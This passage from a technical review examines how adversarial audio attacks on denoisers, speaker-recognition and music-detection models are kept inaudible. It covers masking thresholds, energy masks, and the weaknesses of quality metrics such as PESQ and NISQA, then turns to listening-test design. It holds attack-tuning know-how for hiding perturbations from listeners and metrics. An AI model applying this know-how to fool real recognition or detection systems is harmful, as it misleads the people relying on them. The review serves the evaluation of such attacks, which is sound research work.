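Their attack clips the perturbation once after every gradient step, so later clips remove some of the excess that earlier ones left, but each new step can add more. The excess should be smaller after a loud sound, where their post-masking model lowers a 60 dB threshold by about 16 dB over the first frame, than before one, where the threshold changes much more abruptly. These figures are calculated, and finding the actual excess would require measuring the finished perturbations.

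In their simulated room experiments, where simple clipping doesn't work, Schwarzer and colleagues add up the excess over the threshold across all cells, aim for 1 dB below the threshold, and repeat until the excess is zero. The same procedure could remove any excess left after the last clip of an ordinary attack.

Anyone who has both recordings can check the result without knowing how the perturbation was made. They can subtract the original from the perturbed recording to get δ, then compare its STFT with the threshold. A useful report would include the share of cells above the threshold, the largest excess and φ. It would also include the same measurements with the frame boundaries shifted by a few milliseconds, because a perturbation that stays below the threshold in one set of frames can exceed it in another.

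Xu's method raises the same question. Over 80 iterations, it clamps the spectrum of the altered recording after each step and keeps the original phase. Xu says that the limits are strictly enforced and that reconstruction is reliable because the overlapping windows add up to a constant. But that property guarantees exact reconstruction only for a spectrum that came from a real waveform, and a spectrum that combines altered magnitudes with the original phases generally doesn't correspond to one.

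The limits Xu used also allow larger changes than the threshold alone would. They can be set so that bins above the threshold stay unchanged and the others rise only as far as the threshold. In the experiments, however, bins above the threshold could move up or down by 0.15 on a logarithmic scale. This allows amplitude changes of up to 16% (1.3 dB) if the logarithm is natural, or up to 41% (3 dB) if it is base 10.

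Even with the clamp in place, Xu needed another term that discourages abrupt changes in δ over time. Removing it produced audible, abruptly varying noise. Predicted quality on a five-point scale fell from 3.80 to 2.74 for one of the two cloning models tested and from 3.64 to 2.83 for the other. The limits on each cell were the same with and without the term, which is good evidence that limits on separate cells miss part of what makes a sound noticeable.

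### Lowering the threshold

Schwarzer and colleagues lower their thresholds by 12 dB, which cuts the permitted amplitude to a quarter. A positive λ raises the thresholds, so their setting corresponds to λ = −12 dB. Schönherr and colleagues tested values of λ up to 50 dB. Two papers can both claim to hide a perturbation by psychoacoustic masking while permitting levels more than 60 dB apart, so a reader needs to know the offset and its sign.

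The researchers chose 12 dB by listening to many attacked recordings themselves. That is about enough to offset the error from checking δ one bin at a time, which with their 512-sample frames reaches about 7 dB near 1,000 Hz and 13 dB near 4,000 Hz. It leaves little margin for other errors at high frequencies.

They also tried offsets of 8 and 16 dB, using the faster post-masking decay from their listening study with the 16 dB offset. They tested four speech denoisers, looking for perturbations that would make the output unintelligible. On average, the perturbations did substantial damage at all three offsets. The choice of offset mattered most when the recording had little background noise and no echo, which left less sound to mask the perturbation. The researchers heard crackling in a sample recording with the 8 dB offset but not with the tighter settings. However, most of their automatic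 measures showed no significant difference in the quality of the attacked recordings.

### Comparing constraints at equal strength

A weak attack can be quiet under any constraint, so a fair comparison of constraints has to hold attack strength fixed. Schwarzer and colleagues did this in an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces parts of a method. They measured damage as the denoiser's output score minus its input score on STOI, an automatic estimate of speech intelligibility. Their full method reached about −1.1, meaning the denoiser made the speech much less intelligible. For three simpler constraints, they searched for the tightest limit that still allowed at least as much damage. They also included Qin and colleagues' threshold without adjusting it.

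| Constraint on δ | Limit | Change in STOI |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ norm of the STFT | 0.04 | about −1.1 or lower |
| L2 norm of the STFT | 18 | about −1.1 or lower |
| Frequency masking only | threshold lowered by 8.4 dB | about −1.1 or lower |
| Frequency masking only, as in Qin and colleagues | threshold unchanged | about −1.4 |
| Frequency and temporal masking | threshold lowered by 12 dB | about −1.1 |

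The norm limits left energy at times and frequencies where it was easy to hear. This result is the experiment's clearest support for using a threshold instead of a norm, because the attacks were about equally strong. The unchanged threshold gave the most audible artefacts but also the strongest attack, so some of the difference comes from the extra strength. Either of the two lowered thresholds might give the less noticeable result, because the full method has the larger offset but temporal masking raises its threshold near sudden changes in loudness.

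The experiment used one speech clip, one denoiser and one level of background noise, and the researchers judged audibility themselves. They published the samples so that others can listen.

Wang and colleagues reported that, in a speaker-recognition attack, perturbations shaped by frequency masking were less audible than norm-limited ones even when they had more energy. This agrees with the ablation, since a masking threshold permits a lot of energy where the recording can mask it.

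### Combining a threshold with a size limit

Some recent attacks apply the threshold loosely and add a strict limit on the perturbation's overall size. In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, the attack tries to make a denoiser output a different sentence chosen by the attacker. It scales the gradient by the room below the threshold in each cell, leaves out the second factor that Schönherr and colleagues used, and shrinks the whole perturbation whenever its L2 norm exceeds a budget. Shrinking δ by a single factor lowers every cell, so this step cannot push any of them over the threshold. The perturbation therefore always meets the size limit in the spectrum that the attack works on, but it can still exceed the threshold, which only guides the search.

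The next table shows the results for one denoiser with the L2 budget fixed at 10. The word error rate compares the denoiser's output with the attacker's sentence and is averaged over five versions of the speech recogniser Whisper.

| Allowance λ | Word error rate | SNR of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 15% | 8.2 dB |
| 40 dB | 20% | 10.0 dB |
| 20 dB | 20% | 12.9 dB |
| 10 dB | 49% | 12.1 dB |
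| 0 dB | 137% | 7.9 dB |

Tightening λ from 40 to 20 dB weakened the perturbation without reducing the attack's success. Tightening it to 0 dB made the attack fail and the perturbation stronger overall. One likely reason is that the optimiser, unable to reach its target, keeps adding energy in the cells where it is still allowed until it reaches the L2 budget. Schönherr and colleagues also found their best SNR at λ = 20 dB, on a very different system. The L2 budget also had a strong effect. With λ fixed at 20 dB, reducing the budget from 10 to 3 raised the SNR to 32.5 dB and the word error rate to 117%.

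An attack's success also depends on the type of model. At λ = 20 dB and a budget of 10, a denoiser that generates speech step by step from random noise had a word error rate of 80%, compared with 20% for the denoiser in the table, and the perturbations used against it had a lower SNR. A setting that hides an attack on one model may therefore be too tight for an attack on another to work, and an attacker who needs it to work will loosen the setting.

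In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) attacked the explanations of models that detect AI-generated music. These explanations are heat maps of the parts of a recording that most influenced the decision. The attack changes the map but not the decision. It minimises the sum of three terms: the similarity between the old and new maps, a penalty for changing the decision, and a penalty for exceeding the masking threshold. It also limits the size of each sample.

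The audibility penalty used by Kitłowski and colleagues squares the excess over the masking threshold in each cell. A 10 dB excess in one cell therefore adds ten times as much to the penalty as a 1 dB excess in each of ten cells, whereas a plain hinge penalty would treat the two cases the same. Squaring discourages large local breaches, but small ones add very little, and the pressure to remove them fades as the level nears the threshold. The researchers credit the quality of their recordings to "bounding noise within human masking thresholds", but a penalty of this kind doesn't set a bound. The only strict limit in their attack is on sample values.

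They found that the recordings on which the attack changed the map most were dense, with energy spread over many frequencies, as in rock and electronic music. Those on which it changed the map least were sparse, with wide swings in loudness and frequent silences, as in classical and acoustic music. They suggest that busy recordings offer more masking, which fits the lower φ that Schönherr and colleagues measured in music than in speech. Testing an attack only on dense music would make it look less audible than it would be on a solo piano recording.

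### Loud cells and quiet cells

Other attacks skip the masking threshold and restrict δ to cells chosen by the energy of the recording. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* allows changes only where the magnitude of the recording's STFT is above −70 dB. It applies this mask to the random starting perturbation, to the gradients and after each update, to avoid what the paper calls "perceptible low-energy regions". This is reasonable because a quiet cell in a pause has little sound to hide a change. But the cut-off may exclude very little. If samples run from −1 to 1 and the transform has no further scaling, −70 dB is only a few decibels above the rounding noise of a 16-bit file, and ordinary background noise would pass. The mask also doesn't limit how strong δ can be in the cells that pass.

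Park and Kim (2026), in *An Effective Energy Mask-based Adversarial Evasion Attacks against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition*, use a much higher cut-off. They find the peak energy of a recording after discarding the top 5% of cells, and keep only cells no more than 20 dB below that peak. Their formulas set the mask to 1 for loud cells and 0 for quiet ones, and their introduction also refers to distorting high-energy components. However, in their conclusion they describe the method as targeting low-energy regions, and the abstract can be read the same way.

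The restriction did little to weaken the attack. On one speaker-recognition model, the iterative version of the method raised the equal error rate (the error rate when false acceptances and false rejections are equally likely) from 0.25% to 44.04%. A similar iterative attack without the mask raised it to 42.12%. The SNR was 38.1 dB with the mask and 33.5 dB without it. Some of that gain is automatic, because a perturbation that changes fewer cells has less total energy. Park and Kim limit δ to the same maximum in every cell they keep and do not calculate a masking threshold, so their constraint mainly provides a high SNR.

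How much perturbation a quiet cell can hide depends on its neighbours. In the earlier example, an 80 dB masker at 1,000 Hz set a threshold of 57 dB at 1,200 Hz. If the recording itself has only 30 dB at 1,200 Hz, an attacker could add 50 dB there and stay under the calculated threshold. An energy mask like Park and Kim's would forbid this change. In a pause, with nothing louder nearby, the same 30 dB would hide almost nothing, yet an energy mask with a low cut-off would allow changes there. Unlike an energy mask, Xu's strictest setting leaves the cells above the threshold alone and changes only those that the rest of the recording already masks.

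## Checking the result with automatic quality metrics

A calculated masking threshold can be wrong by 10 dB or more, and a listening test takes time and volunteers. Many researchers therefore run a program that scores the quality of the altered recording. Engineers designed most of these programs to grade telephone lines, audio codecs or noise suppressors, where the damage is usually easy to hear, unlike a perturbation at the edge of audibility.

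Nafez and colleagues scored about four hours of Polish speech that they had attacked at an SNR of 27 dB. The speech averaged 0.97 out of 1 on STOI, a measure of intelligibility, and 3.0 out of about 4.5 on PESQ, a measure of quality. They attribute the lower PESQ score mainly to a steady hiss in the silences between words, which they say listeners may faintly hear.

### What the metrics compute

PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) compares an altered recording with the original. It matches the two in level and timing, estimates how loud each would sound at every frequency and moment, and adds up the differences. It then converts the total into a predicted mean opinion score, the average rating from 1 to 5 that a panel of listeners would give. *A Phase Synthesizer for Decorrelation to Improve Acoustic Feedback Cancellation* (2025) lists the usual labels, in which 5 means "imperceptible"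 and 4 means "perceptible but not annoying". A PESQ score of 4 therefore predicts that people will hear the change. Some software reports a raw score from −0.5 to 4.5. On either scale, two identical recordings score only about 4.5. The International Telecommunication Union standardised PESQ in 2001 for telephone networks and replaced it with POLQA in 2011, but most researchers still use PESQ.

STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) also needs the original. It splits both recordings into frequency bands and correlates how the level in each band rises and falls over stretches of about 0.4 seconds. A faint hiss hardly disturbs this pattern when the speech is much louder. STOI also discards frames in which the original is more than 40 dB below its loudest frame, which can remove the pauses where a listener is most likely to hear δ.

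ViSQOL compares small patches of the two recordings' spectrograms and converts their similarity into a predicted opinion score. *ViSQOL v3* (Chinen, Lim and colleagues, 2020) combined its versions for speech and general audio in one open-source program. PEMO-Q passes both recordings through a model of the ear and correlates the results. *Towards a perceptual distance metric for auditory stimuli* (2020) notes that PEMO-Q's developers intended it for small impairments in audio, so in theory it suits this task best.

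Log-spectral distance is the mean squared difference between the logarithms of the two spectra. It ignores phase, so flipping the sign of every sample gives a distance of zero, whereas the SNR is −6 dB. But it also ignores masking and the threshold in quiet, so raising a cell from −20 to −10 dB SPL, both inaudible, adds as much to the distance as raising one from 50 to 60 dB SPL.

Learned distances replace the hand-built model of the ear with a neural network. In *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences*, Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) asked online workers whether two speech clips were exactly the same or different. The clips differed by noise, echo, compression or similar damage. After each answer, the program estimated the strength of damage at which that listener would say "same" and "different" equally often, and tested that strength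 next. This gave about 55,000 answers, split almost evenly between "same" and "different". The researchers then trained a network to produce a small distance for pairs that people called the same and a larger one for the others. The same research group later developed another metric, CDPAM.

Other networks predict quality from the altered recording alone. NISQA gives an overall score and separate ones for noisiness, coloration, discontinuity and loudness. DNSMOS, built to evaluate noise suppressors, has a version that predicts separate ratings for the speech, the background noise and the overall quality. UTMOS was trained on ratings of synthetic speech. Because these networks don't use the original recording, they can't determine whether it was changed. A perturbation that sounds like ordinary room noise may barely lower the scores, and a recording that was already noisy may score badly without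 any perturbation.

### Scores for barely audible changes

Manocha and colleagues tested several metrics on speech in which software had filled in missing high frequencies, so the versions differed only subtly. Listeners had chosen which of two versions was closer to a reference. PESQ agreed with their choice 38.1% of the time and ViSQOL 44.4%, both worse than guessing. PESQ probably did poorly because it comes from telephony, which carries little high-frequency sound. The just-noticeable-difference network agreed 87.7% of the time. On a second set, with noise, echo and compression, the order reversed: PESQ agreed 86.1% of the time, ViSQOL 84.2% and the network 71.8%. A metric's accuracy on one kind of distortion is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

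In *FoolHD*, Shamsabadi, Teixeira and colleagues (2020) relied on two of these metrics, without a listening test, to call their attack on a speaker-identification system highly imperceptible. The table compares their attack with an older iterative attack that has an L∞ limit.

| Attack | PESQ (higher = closer to the original) | Just-noticeable-difference distance (lower = closer) |
|---|---|---|
| FoolHD | 4.37 | 0.97 |
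| Older iterative attack | 3.36 | 1.05 |

The improvement is a full point on PESQ, which is very large, but only 0.08 on the learned distance, which runs from 0 for identical files to about 5 for random noise. That 0.08 is about a tenth of the typical variation between clips. FoolHD may have removed damage that PESQ penalizes while hardly changing how easily people detect the perturbation, or the network behind the learned distance may be insensitive to this kind of change. Only a listening test could show which explanation is right.

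When Schwarzer and colleagues compared masking offsets of 8, 12 and 16 dB, they heard crackling only at 8 dB. They also rated the attacked recordings with STOI, ViSQOL, NISQA, DNSMOS and Whisper's word accuracy, and only the NISQA scores differed significantly between the three settings. They took this to mean that even the loosest setting does very little damage.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the crackling. Two of the five metrics measure intelligibility, which a faint crackle would not affect. The scores are also averaged over four denoisers and a range of noise and echo conditions. Background noise could mask the perturbation in some of these conditions, so the averages could hide a clear difference in the quieter recordings. NISQA may have done better because one of its four dimensions is discontinuity, although Schwarzer and colleagues did not test this explanation. They judged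 the crackling informally from one example, so the comparison is only suggestive. It still shows that a non-significant difference in ViSQOL or DNSMOS is weak evidence that two settings sound alike. *A Phase Synthesizer for Decorrelation to Improve Acoustic Feedback Cancellation* also found that ViSQOL reacted less than PESQ to the distortions studied there.

### How metrics ranked 18,000 altered music clips

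The largest comparison of metrics with listeners in this field is by Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*. They took ten-second clips from 1,000 music tracks and made 18,000 pairs of an original and an altered version, using six kinds of alteration:

- Gaussian noise with an L2 limit
- uniform noise with an L∞ limit
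- noise in one randomly chosen Bark band
- a pitch shift of up to five semitones
- a speed change of up to 20%
- dynamic range compression, which reduces the gap between loud and quiet passages

The 200 volunteers, 50 of whom had a musical background, listened on their own headphones. At least five volunteers rated each pair from 1 (identical) to 5 (dissimilar). In a second task, a volunteer heard an original with two of its six altered versions and chose the more similar one. The 45,000 choices covered all 15 combinations once for each of 3,000 originals. Each altered version's score was the number of times it was chosen, from 0 to 5.

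Liu and colleagues then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely each metric's ranking of the versions in the test set matched the listeners' ranking. A value of 1 means the two orders were the same, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Metric | Rank correlation with listeners' choices |
|---|---|
| NOMAD (learned, for speech) | 0.21 |
| CDPAM | 0.22 |
| SNR | 0.26 |
| SESQA (learned, for speech) | 0.27 |
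| PEMO-Q | 0.31 |
| Log-spectral distance | 0.32 |
| Fréchet audio distance, four versions | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| Simpler trained model | 0.55 |
| Liu and colleagues' model | 0.65 |

Fréchet audio distance compares the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from each recording. The best version used MERT, a network trained on music. All the existing metrics correlated less well with the 1-to-5 ratings, from 0.18 for SNR to 0.35 for the MERT version.

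These figures are good evidence that SNR and the common metrics rank altered music poorly when the alterations are of different kinds. They are much weaker evidence about adversarial perturbations, because none of the six alterations came from an optimiser attacking a model. Many were also plainly audible, although Liu and colleagues describe them as imperceptible. A shift of five semitones raises every frequency by a third, and most people would notice music playing 20% faster. The Bark-band noise had between a tenth and half of the band's energy, so it was 3 to 10 dB below the music. In the experiments described earlier, a tone hid noise only when the noise was at least 21 dB weaker.

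SNR also works poorly for pitch and speed changes. Once the altered waveform is out of step with the original, the difference between them has about twice the power of the music, so the SNR is about −3 dB whether the speed changed by 5% or 20%. PEMO-Q was also used outside its intended range, since its developers designed it for small impairments.

Optimised perturbations can sound different from generic noise of equal strength. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), 20 listeners consistently rated the optimised perturbations as sounding better than random ones, especially at higher strengths. A metric that ranks Gaussian noise correctly may therefore still score an attack inaccurately.

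The choice task only ranks the six versions of one clip against each other, so it does not show whether any of them is audible. One version would come out on top even if all six were inaudible and volunteers were guessing, and the least bad would win up to five times even if all six were obvious. Liu and colleagues also report how well each metric separates noticeable from imperceptible changes, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 56% for SNR and 81% for their model. They do not explain where they drew the line between the two, and the volunteers' choices cannot determine it. Because each comparison had only one judge, the scores also vary a good deal by chance, so even a perfect metric would fall short of 1.

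Liu and colleagues trained the 0.65 model to give an original and its altered version similar codes, and unrelated clips different codes. During training, they used the listening scores only to decide when to stop. The only split they describe is 80% training and 20% test data, so the clips used for stopping may have overlapped with the test clips, which would make the 0.65 optimistic. The model also received the type and settings of each alteration during training. Someone checking a real attack has no such settings to enter, so the model would need to be tested on optimised perturbations before anyone relied on it for them.

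### How metrics rated altered speech

Duan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, ran a smaller comparison for attacks on speaker recognition. They made 90 altered clips from 30 speech recordings. Thirty clips had added Gaussian noise at SNRs from 0 to 30 dB, 30 had environmental sounds such as wind, engines, whistling, animals or music, and 30 had changes to the voice itself, with pitch shifts of up to 25 semitones (just over two octaves) or speeds from half to double. Thirty students rated how similar each clip was to its original, from 1 to 7.

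The next table gives the rank correlation of each metric with these ratings. The L2 and L∞ norms should correlate negatively, since a larger perturbation should make the audio sound less like the original. The signal-to-carrier ratio is an SNR in which the added sound counts as the noise. The harmonics-to-noise ratio is a measure of voice quality from speech science.

| Metric | Noise | Environmental sounds | Pitch and speed | All 90 clips |
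|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | −0.93 | −0.28 | −0.10 | −0.37 |
| L∞ norm | −0.92 | −0.48 | −0.01 | −0.46 |
| Signal-to-carrier ratio | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| NISQA | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Speech-regression score | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The two norms that researchers often criticise did best on plain noise but failed on the other kinds of perturbation, where the character of the added sound mattered more than its size. The signal-to-carrier ratio did surprisingly badly on plain noise, given that it is the L2 norm relative to the recording. If the recordings differed in loudness and the students did not adjust the volume, they may have responded to the absolute level of the noise, but 30 clips are too few to tell.

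NISQA ranked clips well within the noise and environmental groups but almost at random across all 90 clips. Duan and colleagues suggest that this is because its training data contained noise and environmental sounds but little altered speech. It probably also matters that NISQA scores a clip without comparing it to the original. Speech shifted up by several semitones can still be clean, so a program without the original has no basis for lowering its score, while a listener who has heard the original rates the two as very different. This makes a metric's average a risky way to compare an attack that adds noise with one that alters the voice.

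The best performer is a model that Duan and colleagues fitted to their own speech samples, following earlier work on music. Its correlations will be too high if those samples included the rated clips. Another problem is that the students rated how alike the speakers sounded, with 7 for the most similar. Someone can hear a whistle behind a voice and still give it a 7, so even a perfect prediction of these ratings would not show which perturbations were audible.

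### When the metric becomes the target

Optimising for a quality metric can raise the score through changes that the metric's designers never considered. de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *The PESQetarian* by training a model that removes noise from speech purely to maximise PESQ. It reached 3.82, which would have counted as state of the art, but it added high-pitched artefacts, and ten audio experts rated its output worse than the noisy recordings it was meant to clean.

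A simpler trick raised the average PESQ score of the noisy test recordings from 1.97 to 3.46 by changing one sample in each. The researchers replaced the first sample with a huge value, which a listener would hear as a very loud click. PESQ matches the two recordings it compares by their total power. The click supplies nearly all of that power, so PESQ gets the level of everything else wrong and underestimates the differences. PESQ does not detect the click itself because the window that fades in the first frame multiplies that sample by zero.

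Mixing PESQ with other training goals reduces the problem without removing it. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a speech enhancer, trained with no weight, some weight or more weight on PESQ. Their PESQ scores on familiar test data were 2.91, 3.56 and 3.73, but twelve audio experts preferred them in the opposite order. The study also found that PESQ accounts for 59%, 69% and 91% of the variation in three composite measures often reported beside it, so good scores on all four are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

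Neural predictors overrate some recordings and underrate others. Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, tried to make clean speech sound as bad as possible while keeping its UTMOS score high. When they changed the audio samples directly, the first step added strong white noise and the score fell sharply. The optimiser then adjusted the noise until the score recovered, although the speech was still badly degraded.

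In *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples*, Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022) used small perturbations to lower the ratings predicted by DNSMOS. In their example, a perturbation with a peak 36 dB below that of the speech lowered all three ratings from about 4 to 1. They also played 35 people 30 pairs of clips, some with an adversarial clip and some identical. At most ten people reported a difference for any pair, and one of the two pairs that reached ten was identical.

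Metrics can also mislead when attackers use them to define success. Schwarzer and colleagues tried to ruin a denoiser's output by optimising for DNSMOS, NISQA and Whisper's error rate, but the attack made the denoiser produce noise that exploited the metric. Minimising STOI worked well, since a very low score meant unintelligible speech. When they maximised STOI to make the denoiser speak a chosen sentence, outputs scoring above 0.5 contained at most a faint, robotic hint of that sentence.

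Trying many settings and keeping the one with the best score is a weaker form of the same optimisation, so a score is most trustworthy when neither the attack nor its tuning used that metric or a closely related one. In Huang and Toda's listening test, 14 people rated 80 clips. PESQ, which the attack had not targeted, correlated with their ratings at 0.90 for single clips and 0.96 for averages by method. Most of the clips were obviously damaged, so the result supports using PESQ to grade audible degradation but doesn't show how well it works near the threshold of audibility.

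### Which claims a score can support

STOI or a recogniser's word accuracy can support a claim that people can still follow the speech, preferably with a recogniser that the attack did not target. PESQ or POLQA can support a claim that the result sounds better than a rival attack's if the two recordings line up in time. If they do not, NISQA or DNSMOS is the more sensible choice. Jin and colleagues used NISQA for AudioShield, which rebuilds the speech instead of adding noise to it. On average, AudioShield scored 0.8 points higher than one rival and twice as high as another, but below unaltered speech, at 3.99. This is reasonable evidence of better quality, and they also asked people about it.

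Duan and colleagues' table suggests that automatic metrics are safer for comparing settings of a single attack than for comparing different kinds of attack. Even between settings, finding no difference means little unless the metric has detected differences of that size before. The score φ, the average excess over the masking threshold, can likewise show that one setting exceeds the threshold less than another, subject to errors in the threshold itself.

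None of these metrics can establish that a perturbation is imperceptible. The just-noticeable-difference network comes closest, because it is trained on listeners' judgements of whether two recordings sound different, but those judgements concern noise, echo and compression rather than optimised perturbations. A high opinion score predicts that listeners will approve of a sound, which they can do even when they hear the perturbation. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* treats high ratings for its generated adversarial music as a sign of imperceptibility, although listeners must have heard the music to rate it.

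A poor score is more informative than a good one. A PESQ of 3 on a correctly aligned recording is a good reason to expect that listeners will hear the change, and a researcher can compute it quickly before recruiting them. Because averages can hide the worst cases, the researcher can also include the lowest-scoring clips in the listening test alongside a random sample.

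## Designing a listening test

The result of a listening test depends heavily on the task. The table lists six common tasks, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest for a perturbation to pass.

| Task | Score from guessing | Claim that a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the words | depends on the text | People still understand the speech |
| Hear one clip and answer "do you hear noise?" | depends on the listener | The perturbation goes unnoticed without the original, if clean clips get "yes" just as often |
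| Rate several versions from 0 to 100 (MUSHRA) | none | The quality is close to the original's |
| Choose the original of two clips | 50% | Listeners cannot identify the altered clip |
| Say whether two clips are the same or different | depends on the listener | Listeners cannot tell the clips apart, if the test includes identical pairs |
| Say whether X is A or B (ABX) | 50% | Listeners cannot tell the clips apart |

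Transcription measures only understanding, so Schwarzer and colleagues ran a separate ABX test. Listeners had to finish transcribing before the ABX trials began. No listener transcribed two versions of the same clip, since people transcribe a sentence more easily once they have heard it.

Asking listeners which of two clips is the original works only if they know what an original sounds like. If a perturbation makes speech slightly brighter, people may hear the difference every time but pick the perturbed clip because they prefer it. Over many trials, a score of 30% is therefore as good evidence of audibility as 70%. Leventhal and Huynh note that researchers usually test only whether listeners score above chance, and describe a two-tailed test that can also detect scores below chance.

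In same-or-different and ABX tasks, listeners can use any difference they hear without knowing which clip is the original. ABX scores also don't depend on how readily someone answers "different", but the listener has to keep three sounds in mind, which lowers the score for a given ability to hear the difference.

### False alarms

A listening test needs unaltered clips, or identical pairs in a same-or-different test, to measure false alarms, which are reports of a noise or difference that isn't there. Suppose 30% of listeners report noise in an altered clip. If 30% also report noise in the original, the perturbation has probably made no difference, but if only 2% do, many listeners heard it.

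Subtracting the false alarms from the correct detections is not enough, because people differ in how sure they want to be before they say yes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to separate this habit, called response bias, from sensitivity, the ability to hear the difference. Their measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

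The hit rate is the share of altered clips that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean clips that do. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of 0 means the listener cannot tell the two kinds of clip apart.

Suppose a cautious listener reports noise in 30% of altered clips and 10% of clean ones, and a less cautious listener reports it in 60% and 31%. Both have a d′ of about 0.75, so they differ only in how readily they say yes. Subtracting the rates gives 20 and 29 points, which wrongly suggests that the second listener hears better. The d′ comparison assumes that what listeners experience follows a normal distribution with the same spread for clean and altered clips.

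Identical pairs help only if the analysis compares the answers on them with the answers on the altered pairs. Lin and colleagues gave each participant 21 altered pairs and 9 identical ones, and treated 15 correct answers out of 30 as the score expected from guessing. But a listener who hears no difference and answers "identical" every time scores 9. One who hears ten of the 21 perturbations and answers "identical" to the rest scores 19, which their test does not distinguish from guessing at the usual 5% level. This second listener answers "different" on 10 of the 21 altered pairs and none of the 9 identical ones. A gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

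### What a score of 60% means

In a two-choice test, a listener who hears nothing is still right half the time. Suppose a listener truly hears the difference in 20 of 100 trials and guesses in the other 80. About 40 of the guesses will be right, for a total of 60. If p is the proportion of correct answers, the share of trials truly detected is therefore

2p − 1

Correcting for guessing gives 20% for a score of 60% and 10% for a score of 55%. The correction assumes that the listener either hears the difference clearly or has no idea, but a listener may also have a faint impression that is right slightly more often than not.

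Signal detection theory allows for such impressions, and the sensitivity it infers from a score depends on the task. When a listener chooses the original of two clips, d′ is √2·z(p), so a score of 60% means a d′ of 0.36. A listener with a d′ of 1 would score 76% on that task but only 58% to 60% in an ABX test, depending on the model of how the listener compares the three sounds. A 60% ABX score can therefore reflect a much more audible difference than a 60% score on choosing the original, although the guessing correction gives 20% for both. *Statistical Analysis of ABX Results Using Signal Detection Theory* (Boley and Lester, 2009) applies the theory to ABX tests.

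### The ITU's two kinds of test

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes separate recommendations for obvious and subtle damage. The MUSHRA test, which is for obvious damage, comes from the ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), also called BS.1534. Listeners switch freely between a labelled original and up to 12 unlabelled versions, which include a hidden copy of the original and at least two degraded versions called anchors. The two standard anchors are copies of the original, one without the frequencies above 3,500 Hz and the other without those above 7,000 Hz.

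MUSHRA is for medium and large impairments. The ITU warns that the results may be invalid if most versions score between 80 and 100, where a barely audible perturbation should score. If listeners consistently rate the perturbed version below the hidden original, they can hear the change. Similar ratings are weak evidence that they can't, because listeners may not mark down a faint hiss when the anchors sound so much worse.

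The 7,000 Hz anchor is also a poor fit for speech-recognition files, which usually contain nothing above 8,000 Hz. The filter therefore removes only the top 1,000 Hz, where most speech has little energy. ITU advises excluding listeners who rate this anchor above 90 on more than 15% of items, not counting items where more than a quarter of the panel did so, since the filter may have barely changed them. ITU also prefers anchors that resemble the distortion being tested. Eisenhofer and colleagues made one by adding together the noise from three adversarial examples, so that its segmental SNR was at least 6 dB lower than that of any of the three.

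The right model for testing subtle differences is ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), known as BS.1116. Clip A is always the original. B and C are the original and the altered version in random order, and the listener grades both against A, from 5 for "imperceptible" to 1 for "very annoying". Researchers analyse the difference between the two grades, which averages about zero for someone who cannot tell B from C.

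The ITU does not accept a finding of no difference unless the researcher shows that the test was sensitive enough to detect one. If every version seems flawless, the researcher should mix in anchors with flaws known to be audible to expert listeners but not to inexperienced ones. If some listeners miss these flaws, the researcher has to replace those listeners and repeat the test.

Adversarial-audio researchers usually use much easier attention checks. Schwarzer and colleagues made theirs by raising the masking threshold 16 dB, whereas they lowered it 16 dB for the perturbations under test. Passing a check that allows a perturbation 32 dB stronger shows that a listener was paying attention, but not that they could hear a small difference.

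ITU also allows researchers to drop listeners who appear to be guessing, but never those who only disagree with the average. In an imperceptibility study, researchers should use anchors or a separate pre-test to decide whom to drop. If 20 people all guess and the researcher keeps the ten best scores, the average of those ten will be above 50% even though nobody heard anything.

### Why "not significant" does not mean imperceptible

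Suppose listeners answer 110 of 200 independent two-choice trials correctly (55%). Guessing would produce a score this high or higher about 9% of the time, so the result is not significantly above chance by the usual 5% standard. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true scores reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 48% to 62%. After correcting for guessing, listeners might have detected anywhere from none to nearly a quarter of the perturbations.

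The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. With 200 trials, a listener needs 113 correct answers for a significant result. Someone whose true score is 55% will reach that only about 36% of the time. The next table gives the approximate number of independent trials needed for 80% power.

| True score | Share of trials truly detected | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 40 |
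| 60% | 20% | 160 |
| 55% | 10% | 620 |
| 52% | 4% | 3,900 |

These figures are for a one-tailed test at the 5% level. A two-tailed test needs about 780 trials for a true score of 55%. The ITU recommends no more than 10 to 15 trials in a session, so the 620 trials for the one-tailed test would take at least 42 sessions.

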